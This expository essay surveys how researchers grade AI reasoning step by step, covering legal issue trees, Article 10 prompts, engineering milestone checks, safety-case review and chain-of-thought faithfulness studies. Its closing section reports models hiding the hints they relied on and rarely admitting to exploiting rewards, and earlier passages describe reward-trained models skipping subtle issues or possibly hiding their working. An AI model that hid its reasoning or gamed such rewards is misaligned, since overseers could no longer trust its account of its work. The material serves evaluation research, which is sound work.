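Writing a reference solution for every case takes an expert's time. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) takes its criteria from court judgments instead. A language model converted 24,406 judgments by South Korean district courts into trees, which make up the LEGIT (legal issue trees) dataset. Each tree has the plaintiff's claim and the court's order at the top, and the issues on which the order depends below. Each issue includes a party's argument and the court's conclusion, and can be divided into smaller issues.

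A model reads the facts and the claim, then predicts the order and explains it. The score has three parts:

- 5 points if the order matches the court's.
- 2 points for coverage, divided equally among the issues. The answer earns an issue's share by raising it.
- 3 points for correctness, also divided equally. The answer earns an issue's share by raising it and reaching the court's conclusion.

Suppose a court has ordered Anna to pay for Carla's saddle, and the tree has four issues below the order. Each issue is then worth 0.5 for coverage and 0.75 for correctness. Here are two possible answers:

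| | Court | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: Anna must pay | Yes | Yes: 5 | No: 0 |
| 1. Anna was the dog's keeper | Yes | Yes: 1.25 | No: 0.5 |
| 1.1. She controlled the dog and paid for its food | Yes | Yes: 1.25 | Yes: 1.25 |
| 1.2. Six weeks was more than a passing period | Yes | Not raised: 0 | No: 0.5 |
| 2. Carla owned the bicycle | Yes | Not raised: 0 | Yes: 1.25 |
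| Total | | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The second answer covers every issue and differs from the court only on the six weeks, the point on which lawyers could reasonably disagree. The first omits that point and scores more than twice as high, though a German examiner would probably prefer the second.

Two groups of licensed lawyers applied the trees to answers in 44 cases, and their scores agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.87. That is much higher agreement than examiners or physicians usually reach, but the lawyers had an easier task. They checked whether an answer raised an issue and matched the court's conclusion, and did not have to judge the quality of the argument. Half of the score also depends on the order alone, which is easy to compare.

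LLM judges from OpenAI and Google agreed with the lawyers reasonably well, with alphas from 0.62 to 0.74. When they differed, the LLMs were usually more lenient. They gave credit for an issue when the answer discussed a similar but legally distinct concept, and they rarely missed an issue the lawyers had credited. Small open models were much worse judges, with an alpha of 0.20 for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 in the comparison.

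Dividing the task into issues also made the judges more consistent. They agreed with each other less when Lee and colleagues gave them the full judgment and asked for one overall score from 0 to 10. The point scheme for the Munich exam similarly made human examiners more consistent.

The models that Lee and colleagues tested are now of historical interest. The best of them, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71 out of 10.

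### Why training on the tree made a model skip issues

Lee and colleagues also used the score as a reward to train the small 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Its average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, compared with 4.31 when they rewarded only the correct order. The model trained on the whole tree even predicted the order more accurately than the one rewarded only for the order. This agrees with the medical experiments, in which step rewards helped as long as training also rewarded the right answer. Lee and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

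The gain came from correctness, while coverage fell. The fall in coverage is puzzling at first, because a model never loses points for raising an issue. In the example above, a model earns 0.5 points for raising an issue and getting it wrong, and 0 for not raising it.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the cause is that mistakes spread up the tree. They found that a model was more likely to be wrong about an issue if it had misjudged one of the smaller issues below it than if it had overlooked them all. So a wrong step can make the model get the order wrong and lose 5 points. If raising a doubtful issue lowers the chance of a correct order by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points, which cancels what the model gains by raising it. If the risk is any greater, the model scores more on average by leaving the issue out. Training then teaches it to avoid subtle issues in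 favor of safe ones.

A lawyer who leaves out a subtle issue is dangerous to a client, since the other side will often raise it. In *State Farm*, the court struck down the agency's decision because the agency had ignored an obvious alternative. A developer could give issue coverage more weight or, as Strecker and colleagues suggest for exams, require a minimum score on essential issues.

Looking up the law didn't have this drawback. When Lee and colleagues placed ten retrieved statutes and precedents ahead of the question, the small model's score rose by about 0.4 points, with gains in all three parts. The reason is unclear, because one of the search methods found only about 4% of the sources the court had cited.

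### Fuller reasoning and the same predictions

In August 2026 Raina and colleagues tested whether telling a model which steps to follow improves its reasoning. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 10. They compared three prompts. The first gave no guidance on method, the second set out a legal expert's version of the four-step test, and the third had the model work out the steps from the Court's guide.

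Three senior law students marked the presence and fullness of each step against the Court's own reasoning. They covered 22 cases, and each prompt's answers came from 20 of them:

| Prompt | Steps present | Fullness (out of 5) | Correct predictions (22 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always answer "violation" | – | – | 77% |

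The model could already apply the four steps, and the expert's prompt mainly made it do so more reliably and more fully. The predictions didn't improve. The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so answering "violation" every time would have been right 77% of the time. The model predicted 18 cases correctly with the prompt that gave no method, and 17 with each of the other two.

Across all the answers, fullness had almost no correlation with a correct prediction (r = 0.08). Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that answers with higher issue scores were much more likely to get the court's order right. The two teams measured different things. An issue score counts steps whose conclusions match the court's, and these tend to lead to the court's order. A full answer can discuss proportionality at length and still reach the wrong conclusion.

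The sample is also very small. Only five of the 22 cases ended without a violation, so the study could not have detected a moderate improvement in how well the model recognised them. The study shows that full reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, but better reasoning may still have an effect.

Raina and colleagues describe the model's analysis as complete in structure but shallow in substance. Their close reading of individual cases is better evidence for this than the average rating of 4.45 out of 5, which hardly suggests shallow work. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the model wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the restriction was unlawful. An unlawful restriction violates Article 10 without further analysis, but the model went on to the next step without reaching a firm conclusion. It also missed the practical point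 that persuaded the Court, which was that loose pages can carry hidden messages and prison staff can't reasonably check large numbers of them. A test that checks only whether each step is present would pass this answer despite both flaws.

### How 97% agreement can give a kappa of 0.14

On whether a step was present, the three students agreed 97% of the time, yet their kappa was only 0.14. They judged 240 steps, which makes 720 individual marks, and the published averages imply that only 13 of those marks were "missing". If each student had said "missing" at random at that rate, two of them would still have agreed on 96.5% of steps:

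kappa = (0.969 − 0.965) ÷ (1 − 0.965) ≈ 0.14 (before rounding)

Raina and colleagues call the low kappa an artefact of this lopsided distribution, and they are right that it doesn't show careless marking. But the three students disagreed on 11 steps, each of which must have received at least one of the 13 "missing" marks. That leaves at most two marks, so there was no step that all three considered missing. The 97% agreement is therefore evidence that they could agree when a step was present, but not that they could agree when one was absent, which is what an overseer would most need to know. A better test would include answers from which the researchers had deliberately removed a step.

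The ratings for fullness have a similar problem. Students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most scores were 4 or 5, and alpha was only 0.09.

Three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) rated the same answers. On fullness, they agreed with each other more than the students did (alpha of 0.41), but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people.

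The students' marks may be too noisy to support that conclusion. If an alpha of 0.09 is taken as the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three has a reliability of

(3 × 0.09) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a judge that scored each answer's quality perfectly would then correlate with the students' average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. A result of 0.33 is not so far below that. It is unclear from the study whether the judges or the students were the better markers, but both ranked the expert's prompt first and the prompt without a method last.

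### Should experts fix the order of the steps?

The expert's prompt helped GPT-5.4, but in an earlier experiment a similar prompt made several models worse. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, used 1,389 official Chinese documents on insider trading. Legal experts designed a template based on IRAC, and a language model and human annotators filled it in with the details of each decision, such as when the inside information arose, who knew of it and how much they gained. There are about 43 entries per decision. The team's main measure, IRAC recall, is the share of these entries that a model's answer gets right:

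IRAC recall = entries the answer matches ÷ entries in the expert template, averaged over all decisions

Dates and amounts must match exactly, and descriptions only need to be similar in meaning.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, also graded the logic of each answer A, B or C. It gave its own answers 95 out of 100, the highest score of all 19 models, which may be another case of self-preference. Their recall was only 66%, so an answer can score well for logic and still leave out a third of what the official decision relied on.

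The team then told the models to follow the order that experts use, from the formation of the inside information to the penalty. This helped most of the older models, but the judge's scores fell for five of the seven reasoning models, two of them by more than 30 points. Lawyers who read the answers found that the prescribed order had led models to misapply provisions and invent facts. Models did better when told to plan their own steps first, and their plans generally covered the same legal elements.

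These models are now old, and GPT-5.4's results suggest that newer ones can follow a fixed order without harm. Still, a step criterion that requires each element to appear somewhere in the answer seems safer than one that requires a fixed order. A fixed order makes sense when one step determines whether the next is needed, as with lawfulness under Article 10.

### A checker that corrects each step

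Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, used step scores to correct answers as a model wrote them. They trained a process reward model on Hong Kong cases to judge each step in three ways:

- Correctness: does the step fit the facts and follow legal logic?
- Progress: does it bring the argument closer to a judgment?
- Potential: when a model completes the argument from this step several times, what share of the attempts reach the court's decision?

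The lowest of the three becomes the step's score. If it is below 0.5, the system assigns the step to one of eight types of error and applies a remedy designed with legal experts. For example, it looks up the statute and relevant precedents if the step misapplies a legal principle, and runs a short program to redo the calculation if the amount of compensation is wrong.

The full system correctly predicted whether the plaintiff would win in 80.3% of Hong Kong cases, compared with 74.5% without the checking and correction. Shi and colleagues also labelled 160 steps by hand, and the checker agreed with 85.7% of their labels. Agreement fell most, to 78.3%, when they left out potential.

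Potential is the same forecast of the final result that *Math-Shepherd* used in mathematics, and it works badly when both sides have a case. Suppose the court decided that Anna was the dog's keeper, but a model writes that she had always expected to give it back and so was only looking after it. Most continuations from that step will conclude that she does not have to pay, so the step's potential will be close to zero. Because only the lowest score counts, the system will treat a reasonable argument as an error.

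### Criteria that do not come from a judgment

Two other projects from 2025 avoid this dependence on a court's decision. For PRBench, the data company Scale AI recruited lawyers and finance professionals to write 1,100 realistic tasks and 19,356 criteria for marking the answers, about 18 per task. A lawyer who writes a criterion can allow for two defensible conclusions, as German examiners do. But the criteria fit only the tasks they were written for, so a law firm would have to pay a lawyer to write more for a new client's problem.

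LeMAJ splits an answer to a legal question into small statements, called legal data points, and an LLM judge assesses them one at a time, without a reference answer or criteria for each task. According to Raina and colleagues, this brought the judge's marks closer to those of human experts. An answer about Anna might yield "Anna paid for the dog's food", "the court held that the farmer was a keeper" and "Anna's position is closer to the farmer's than to the friend's". The judge can check the first against the facts and the second against the earlier case. The third is the real legal question, and isolating it doesn't make it easier to answer. If the answer leaves out an argument, there is no statement to check, so someone has to look for omissions separately.

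### Is a court's judgment a fair answer key?

A court's judgment settles a dispute for the parties unless they appeal, so it is a fair answer key for testing whether a model can predict what a court will do. It is a weaker answer key for grading legal reasoning, because the losing argument may have been nearly as good as the winning one, or better.

Judges at the European Court of Human Rights have disagreed about how Article 10 applies. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the court upheld a ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. *Bédat v. Switzerland* concerned a journalist fined for publishing confidential material from a criminal investigation. A panel of seven judges found a violation in 2014 by four votes to three, but two years later the Grand Chamber, a larger panel that can reconsider such rulings, found no violation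 by fifteen votes to two. A benchmark built in 2015 would therefore have marked the answer "no violation" as wrong, and one built in 2017 would have marked it as right, even though the facts and arguments had not changed.

Dataset builders try to avoid such cases, with partial success. Lee and colleagues kept only orders they considered fixed by law. They removed criminal cases and any judgment containing terms such as "compensation for damages", because judges have discretion over sentences and often over the sums awarded. This filter would have excluded Carla's claim. It removes cases where judges have discretion over the amount but keeps those with disputed facts or vague standards. One of their examples depends on whether a death was an accident with an external cause or the result of an existing condition, and two careful judges could weigh the evidence differently.

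Shi and colleagues left out the decisions of Hong Kong's two appeal courts because those decisions often abbreviate the facts. This keeps lower-court judgments but omits the appeal decisions that correct them. Neither team lists a later reversal as a reason for dropping a case, so a higher court may have rejected some of the answers treated as correct.

The statement of facts can also favour the court's answer, because judges write it after hearing both sides and often after making up their minds. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 add facts, with the court's reasoning and decision in view, until the description was sufficient to support the decision. They then checked that it didn't reveal the result. A model that does well on such a summary may do worse on a lawyer's file, where nobody has yet sorted the relevant facts from the rest. A summary can also put the model at a disadvantage by leaving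 out information the court had. In *Tergek*, the Court accepted that the restriction was lawful because the parties had not disputed it. The model never saw the parties' arguments, so it could not have known this, but its doubts about lawfulness still counted against it.

One remedy, keeping only unanimous judgments that survived an appeal, would leave a test made up of the easier cases. Removing script concordance questions on which experts disagree is the same mistake.

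A better remedy is to use the court's judgment to grade which issues an answer covers, but not its conclusions on contested issues. A court normally has to address both sides' main arguments, so its judgment is a good list of the issues an answer should raise, whoever won. In LEGIT, this would justify the 2 points for coverage. The other 8 depend on agreeing with the court, but on contested issues a grader could award them for any well-defended conclusion. Where judges dissented, the dissent is an example of such a defence, and it sometimes raises issues that the majority did not address.

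This requires graders who can recognise a good argument for the other side. Nagl and colleagues told their LLM judge to give credit for defensible alternatives, but they report that its disagreements with human markers were partly concentrated in answers that reached their result by a different route from the reference solution. Such an instruction may not be enough, so anyone who relies on an LLM judge for contested questions should test it on well-argued answers that disagree with the reference solution.

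## Does engineering review offer firmer checks on each step?

Engineering review offers firm checks on calculations, but much weaker ones on the assumptions behind them and on arguments that a whole system is safe. Two lawyers can defend opposite answers about whether Anna was the dog's keeper, but two engineers who calculate how much the same load bends the same beam should get the same number. Engineers also have to check that number before construction, because they can't test the design by loading the finished building until it fails.

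Take an invented steel beam that carries part of an office floor. It is 6 metres long and rests on a support at each end. Leaving out the safety factors that a real design would add, an engineer writes five steps:

1. The floor weighs 3 kilonewtons per square metre (kN/m²), and people and furniture add 2.5.
2. The beam carries a strip of floor 3 metres wide, so the load is (3 + 2.5) × 3 = 16.5 kN per metre of beam.
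3. A load w on a beam of length L with a support at each end produces a bending moment of wL²/8.
4. 16.5 × 6² ÷ 8 ≈ 74 kNm.
5. The beam can resist 100 kNm, so it is strong enough.

Anyone can check steps 2 and 4 with a calculator and step 3 with a textbook. But suppose the client plans to fill the room with files that weigh 5 kN/m². The bending moment is then 108 kNm, and the beam is too weak. The mistake is the 2.5 in step 1, which a reviewer can find only by knowing what the room is for.

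### Checking a design before construction

Engineers and Geoscientists British Columbia, which licenses engineers in the province, requires a documented independent review of structural designs. The reviewer must have experience with similar structures and must have taken no part in the design, but can be a colleague. The review takes place once the design is substantially complete, before the engineer issues the drawings for construction. The reviewer considers the overall concept, including the assumed loads and how the structure carries them to the ground, and checks a sample of representative parts. A written record shows what the reviewer examined, which concerns came up and how the designer resolved them.

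Engineering review is mostly expert judgement, backed by a few calculations. The reviewer chooses the steps that matter and checks only those, much as a key-feature problem in medicine tests only the critical decisions.

In Britain, the Institution of Structural Engineers issued guidance in 2026 that uses checking categories and a check certificate. British engineers have long used such categories for temporary works, such as scaffolding and props, under the standard BS 5975:

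| Category | Type of design | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard solution, used within its limits | Another member of the site or design team |
| 1 | Simple design | Another member of the design team |
| 2 | More complex design | Someone who had no involvement in the design |
| 3 | Complex or innovative design | Another organisation |

Under that standard, the certificate confirms that the design meets the brief and the relevant technical standards.

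In categories 2 and 3, the checker normally works from the brief and the drawings without seeing the designer's calculations, so that those calculations can't lead the checker into the same error. The most demanding check is therefore closer to outcome supervision than to a review of the designer's reasoning, with a second engineer's result standing in for the real outcome. A checker who recalculated the beam would catch a slip in step 4. But if the brief said "office", the checker would also use 2.5 and approve a beam too weak for the files.

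### Problems with known intermediate values

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, built an automatic version of this kind of check. They first posted the work in November 2025 and have since revised it to cover newer models. Engineers wrote 150 short programs, called templates, covering five branches of engineering. Each template draws realistic numbers, writes a problem, and computes the answer and every intermediate value. The intermediate and final values that the question doesn't supply are called milestones, and an AI model's score is:

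milestone coverage = milestones the answer reaches ÷ all milestones

A program looks for each milestone's value anywhere in the answer. It allows errors of up to 0.5% and changes of unit, such as metres to millimetres. An LLM judge checks the milestones the program can't find, which are 11% to 24% of the total, depending on the model. The judge receives the correct values, so it doesn't have to solve the problem.

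Three experts reviewed each template, and each expert solved one of its problems by hand before seeing the solution, like a British checker in the higher categories. In the first round, 459 of the 504 hand-worked answers were within 1% of the program's, and 44 of the 45 mismatches led the expert to reject the template. Three LLMs had already screened the templates and passed 147, but a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those. The team revised the faulty templates until every expert approved.

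One problem asks for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride, a heavy gas, at 430 kelvin. It supplies the formula:

viscosity = 0.0000026693 × √(molar mass × temperature) ÷ (molecular diameter² × collision integral)

The molar mass is 146.06 grams per mole, the diameter is 5.128 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and the collision integral, a correction for the forces between molecules, is 1.1895. The correct answer is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds. Qwen3-235B-2507, a 2025 model from Alibaba, answered 6.762 × 10⁻⁵, and its milestones came out as follows:

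| Milestone | Correct value | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Molar mass × temperature | 62,805.8 | Reached (the answer has 62.8058) |
| Diameter² | 26.2964 | Reached |
| Bottom of the fraction | 31.28 | Reached |
| Top of the fraction | 0.00066896 | Missing |
| Viscosity | 0.0000213862 | Missing |
| Energy parameter of the gas | 222.1 | Not needed |
| Reduced temperature | 1.9361 | Not needed |

The coverage is 3/7, or 0.43. A separate arithmetic check redoes each calculation shown in the answer, and it flagged the last division. The model's result for 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹ was 6.762 × 10⁻⁵, but the correct result is about 6.763 × 10¹³.

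The mistake came earlier, when the model converted grams and ångströms to kilograms and metres, as the printed numbers show. The constant in the formula works only with the original units. The division therefore gave an impossible viscosity, but the model wrote a power of ten that looks reasonable for a gas. The milestone check gave credit for the conversion because it treats 62.8058 and 62,805.8 as the same quantity in different units. That tolerance is sensible for final answers, but here it made the check miss the error that spoiled the calculation.

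The measure can also penalize a correct answer for skipping unneeded steps. Engineers use two of the seven milestones to work out the collision integral, which this question supplies, so a perfect answer that left them out would score only 5/7, or 0.71. Rewards based on clinical guidelines have the same problem when there is more than one valid path to an answer.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

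Gull and colleagues gave 2,250 problems to 11 models. The five best scored between 96.9% and 98.8% on final answers, too close together for the test to rank most of them. Their written calculations differed more in accuracy. The arithmetic check flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% of the correct answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 14.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 5 and 23.2% of those from Qwen3-235B-2507. An expert confirmed that 171 of 189 flags were errors.

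The 23.2% is partly due to how much arithmetic Qwen writes out. The check could parse about ten calculations per answer from Qwen, five from Claude and three from DeepSeek. Qwen and Claude made errors at roughly the same rate per calculation. Ranking models by flagged answers would therefore favour a model that leaves out its working, and a developer who used the flags as a training reward could teach a model to do so.

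The team had three experts label every step of 300 answers from five other models to see what the checks miss. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.78 on individual steps and 0.97 on final answers. The physicians who applied HealthBench's written criteria had a kappa below 0.4. Engineering therefore offers firmer step criteria than medicine for examination-style calculations.

The automatic checks fell well short of the experts. In correct answers, an arithmetic check and an LLM judge that reviewed the remaining steps together found only 36% of the steps that experts had marked as flawed. The current version of the arithmetic check finds 43% on its own. It can test only calculations that it can parse, so it skips symbolic algebra and anything the model did without showing the numbers. Process reward models had a different problem, which was that they flagged many sound steps. Only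 about a quarter of the steps that the best of three models flagged in correct answers were wrong.

Nearly all the flawed steps behind correct answers, 175 of 178, were slips in calculation. Such answers contained too few misstated rules to test whether the checks could find them, so Gull and colleagues planted 60. One answer about water flowing in a channel had correctly calculated the hydraulic radius, which is the area of the flow divided by the length of channel wall and bed that it touches:

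R = A/P = 6.48 ÷ 7.5 = 0.864 m

In one test, A/P was changed to P/A but the numbers were left alone, so the arithmetic was still right, every milestone matched and the final answer was correct. Rule-based checks flagged none of the 60 planted errors. Four LLM judges then examined the altered steps one at a time. Grok 4.6 caught the most, with 22, while GPT-5 caught 20 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 8. None of the judges wrongly flagged the original versions.

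These planted errors are milder than the false creatinine rule in the kidney example, because the model used that rule, whereas here it wrote a wrong formula and then calculated with the right one. If it had divided P by A, it would have got 1.157 and missed the milestone. A numerical check can therefore catch many wrong rules that a model uses, but not one that it states without using.

A false rule can also give the right number by luck, as it did for the kidney patient. Engineering has a good remedy, which is to use a template to produce the same problem with new numbers, because a rule that works by luck for one set will usually fail for another. Each model answered 15 versions of each of 150 templates. No model got all 15 wrong on more than five templates, but the share of templates on which a model got all 15 right ranged from 31% to 90%. A hospital could similarly test the creatinine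 rule on invented patients with different baselines, although a doctor would have to check that each patient was medically plausible.

### Eight stages for problems with diagrams

All the problems in EngTrace are text, but engineers often work from drawings. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) tested image-reading models on 696 problems with diagrams. The models had to answer in eight stages: describe the problem, state the assumptions, interpret the diagram, choose the equations, reason from them, do the algebra, interpret the result physically and give the final answer.

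An LLM judge marks each stage separately. It starts from 10 and deducts 2 points for a minor error, 4 for a moderate one, 7 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. A program then lowers the score of any stage that depends on a faulty earlier stage:

adjusted score = stage score × (average adjusted score of the stages it depends on ÷ 10)

Suppose a model misreads a diagram and scores 3 for that stage. A later stage that depends only on the diagram can then score at most 3, even if the work in it is perfect. The German marking scheme does the opposite and forbids graders from punishing one mistake twice. Someone deciding whether to trust a design should let the error limit later scores, because a beam sized perfectly for the wrong load may still collapse. A developer who wants to know which skill a model lacks should instead mark each stage without penalizing earlier errors again.

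The choice has a large effect on the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.0 out of 10 when the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored all eight stages in one pass, and 2.87 under the full stage-by-stage method. Wasiq and colleagues attribute the gap to the leniency of single-pass judges, which is probably part of the explanation. But the stage-by-stage score rises to 4.12 without the rule for dependent stages, and to 4.75 without the extra deductions for omissions, wordiness and impossible results, so much of the drop comes from how the method combines the marks.

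It is unclear which score is closer to an experienced engineer's. The paper reports a correlation of 0.975 with human marks, but these came from nine students who marked four questions while they could see the tool's scores. The students may have kept their marks close to those scores.

The pilot study is more informative about where models fail. More than half of an older Gemini model's errors on buoyancy and torsion problems came from misreading the diagram. If a model reads a 6-metre beam as 5 metres, the beam can be too weak even if every later calculation is correct.

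### Arguing that a system is safe

No formula can show that a driverless car or a drug pump is safe. Regulators in several industries therefore ask the manufacturer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence such as test results is at the bottom. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, summarise the four review steps in the GSN standard, which get harder as they go:

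1. **Comprehension.** Can the reviewer find each claim and the evidence for it?
2. **Well-formedness.** Does the argument go in a circle, leave a claim unsupported or include evidence with no clear role?
3. **Expressive sufficiency.** Is everything complete and clear enough to understand?
4. **Criticism and defeat.** Do the premises together justify the conclusion, and what could defeat it?

A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small drone. The claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". The GSN standard calls this an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. A flight log showing that the same battery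 ran out on the same route would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim itself.

The search for defeaters depends heavily on the reviewer's imagination, and people who want a system approved may not look very hard. Gohar and colleagues therefore sorted published examples into seven categories, including faulty logic, changes in operating conditions and weak evidence. It is faulty logic, for example, to conclude from two one-minute flights that a battery will last for eight minutes. A reviewer could turn this into the step criterion "the tests cover the full length of the flight". However, the categories are based on only six safety arguments, and a list drawn from past cases can miss new dangers.

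Reviewers also keep poor records of the defeaters they consider. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 items that such a record should contain, including who raised the doubt, why the team accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains and what change should reopen the question. The researchers have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested whether the cards help other reviewers. British Columbia's review record serves a similar purpose for buildings.

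### Do reviewers agree about what could go wrong?

Yu and colleagues had four LLMs review four safety and security cases, using one GSN review step at a time. The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their averages were mostly close to 3, but their individual ratings agreed only about as often as expected by chance, with kappas from −0.16 to 0.15. This kind of kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, so it somewhat overstates how much the models disagreed.

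Some of the reviews were useful. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the safety case for a drug pump gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevents overdoses. Other reviews mentioned parts of the argument that did not exist, or failed to list duplicate labels as instructed. An ordinary program can find every duplicate label, unsupported claim and circular argument in a GSN tree, so there is little reason to use an LLM for that part of the review.

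The study had no agreed list of the real flaws in these cases, so it can't show how many the models missed. A single co-author rated all the models' reviews. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Human experts disagree about defeaters too. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two reviewers' marks for defeaters that GPT-4 had written in an earlier study. They concerned a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. One of them warned that the collider relied entirely on a single system to detect beam loss. The reviewers marked whether each defeater said what was wrong, where in the argument it applied and why it mattered, giving 0 if that part was missing, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Their agreement,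 measured by kappa, was low:

| | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Large Hadron Collider | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

In the cruise control case, the reviewers gave the same mark to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. Unlike in the free-expression study, the raw agreement is also poor. The reviewers only had to judge whether each defeater was specific and reasonable. They would probably have disagreed more about whether the danger was real and serious enough to stop the project.

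Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to give the marks instead, and report an average F1 score of 0.84 out of 1, which seems to count a mark as correct if it matches either reviewer. Against each reviewer separately, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69. On the disputed defeaters, it gave the top mark 92% of the time for what was wrong and why it mattered. When one reviewer gives 1 and the other gives 2, a classifier that always answers 2 will always match one of them. The trained classifier is more consistent than the reviewers, but this doesn't show that it can recognise a good defeater.

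### What an exact check needs to know

A program can check a step exactly if it can work out the correct result from information it already has. Arithmetic is the simplest case. A program can also check units if someone has recorded which units each formula requires. With that information, a program could have stopped the viscosity calculation as soon as kilograms entered a formula meant for grams.

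Many clauses in building codes are just as definite. A common rule limits the sag of a floor beam to 1/360 of its length, which is 16.7 mm for the 6-metre beam. A program can pass a calculated sag of 14 mm and fail one of 20 mm. As with the rule-based checks of medical trials, the result is reliable only if the facts entered are correct, and someone first has to identify the clause that applies.

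The choice of model is harder to check. The formula wL²/8 is correct for a beam supported at both ends. If the beam held up a balcony and were supported at only one end, the correct formula would be wL²/2, and the bending moment would be 297 kNm instead of 74 kNm. The arithmetic in step 4 would be correct either way, so a reviewer has to compare the formula with the drawing to find the error.

An assumption such as the 2.5 in step 1 may depend on facts that are not in the file. A step criterion can at least make the assumption visible to someone who knows those facts. For example, a grader can easily check whether the step "states what the room is for and who supplied that information." A client who reads the word "office" can then object that the room will hold files, which the grader could not have known.

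Nobody can write such a criterion for a failure nobody has thought of. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, four months after it opened. The designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but not for the way wind could make such a light, narrow deck twist more and more violently. Rechecking their figures for wind pressure would not have revealed the danger. Before construction, Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the plans for a federal lender, had questioned whether the deck was too narrow for its span. He eventually yielded, largely because of the designer's reputation.

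## If every step passes, is the reasoning sound?

Nobody can recalculate a diagnosis or a legal judgment independently, as a second engineer can with the load on a beam, so a grader has to rely on the model's written account. That account may not describe how the model reached its answer, and it may be shallow even if it contains every required part. If developers use step criteria as training rewards, a model may also learn to meet them without reasoning any better.

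### Does the trace show how the model decided?

Faithfulness is how closely a trace reflects the computation behind the answer. It is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually look for behaviour that doesn't fit the stated reasons. In one example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time.

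Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used planted hints. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options, such as a suggestion from the user or information that the model should not have had. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it:

faithfulness = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

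*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint it was given 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so a detailed trace is not necessarily faithful. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Those models date from early 2025. Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, most of them newer, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the traces. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

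### Tests on legal and medical questions

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested models on seven tasks, including legal questions. They put a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue. An output counted as faithful only if it changed in response to the argument and the model explained any change of position. Of the outputs from 12 open models, 49.7% failed, mostly because the model changed position without saying why.

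Legal questions had the highest faithfulness rate, 70%, compared with 28% for mathematics and 24% for programming. Han and colleagues suggest that legal questions allow several defensible positions, which makes it easier for a model to stay consistent after a planted argument. If so, part of the 70% may come from models following bad legal arguments. Under the study's definition, a model fails if it spots the flaw in a planted argument, explains it and keeps its original answer, because the argument changed nothing, even though a lawyer would want that response.

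The study's results on training are more troubling. Two model families scored about 60% after learning to imitate worked solutions, but fell to 46% and 51% after further training with rewards for correct answers.

In medicine, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the facts in exam questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", a small Llama model went on reasoning about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, edits to a patient's age or sex, a symptom or the severity of a disease had these effects:

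| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
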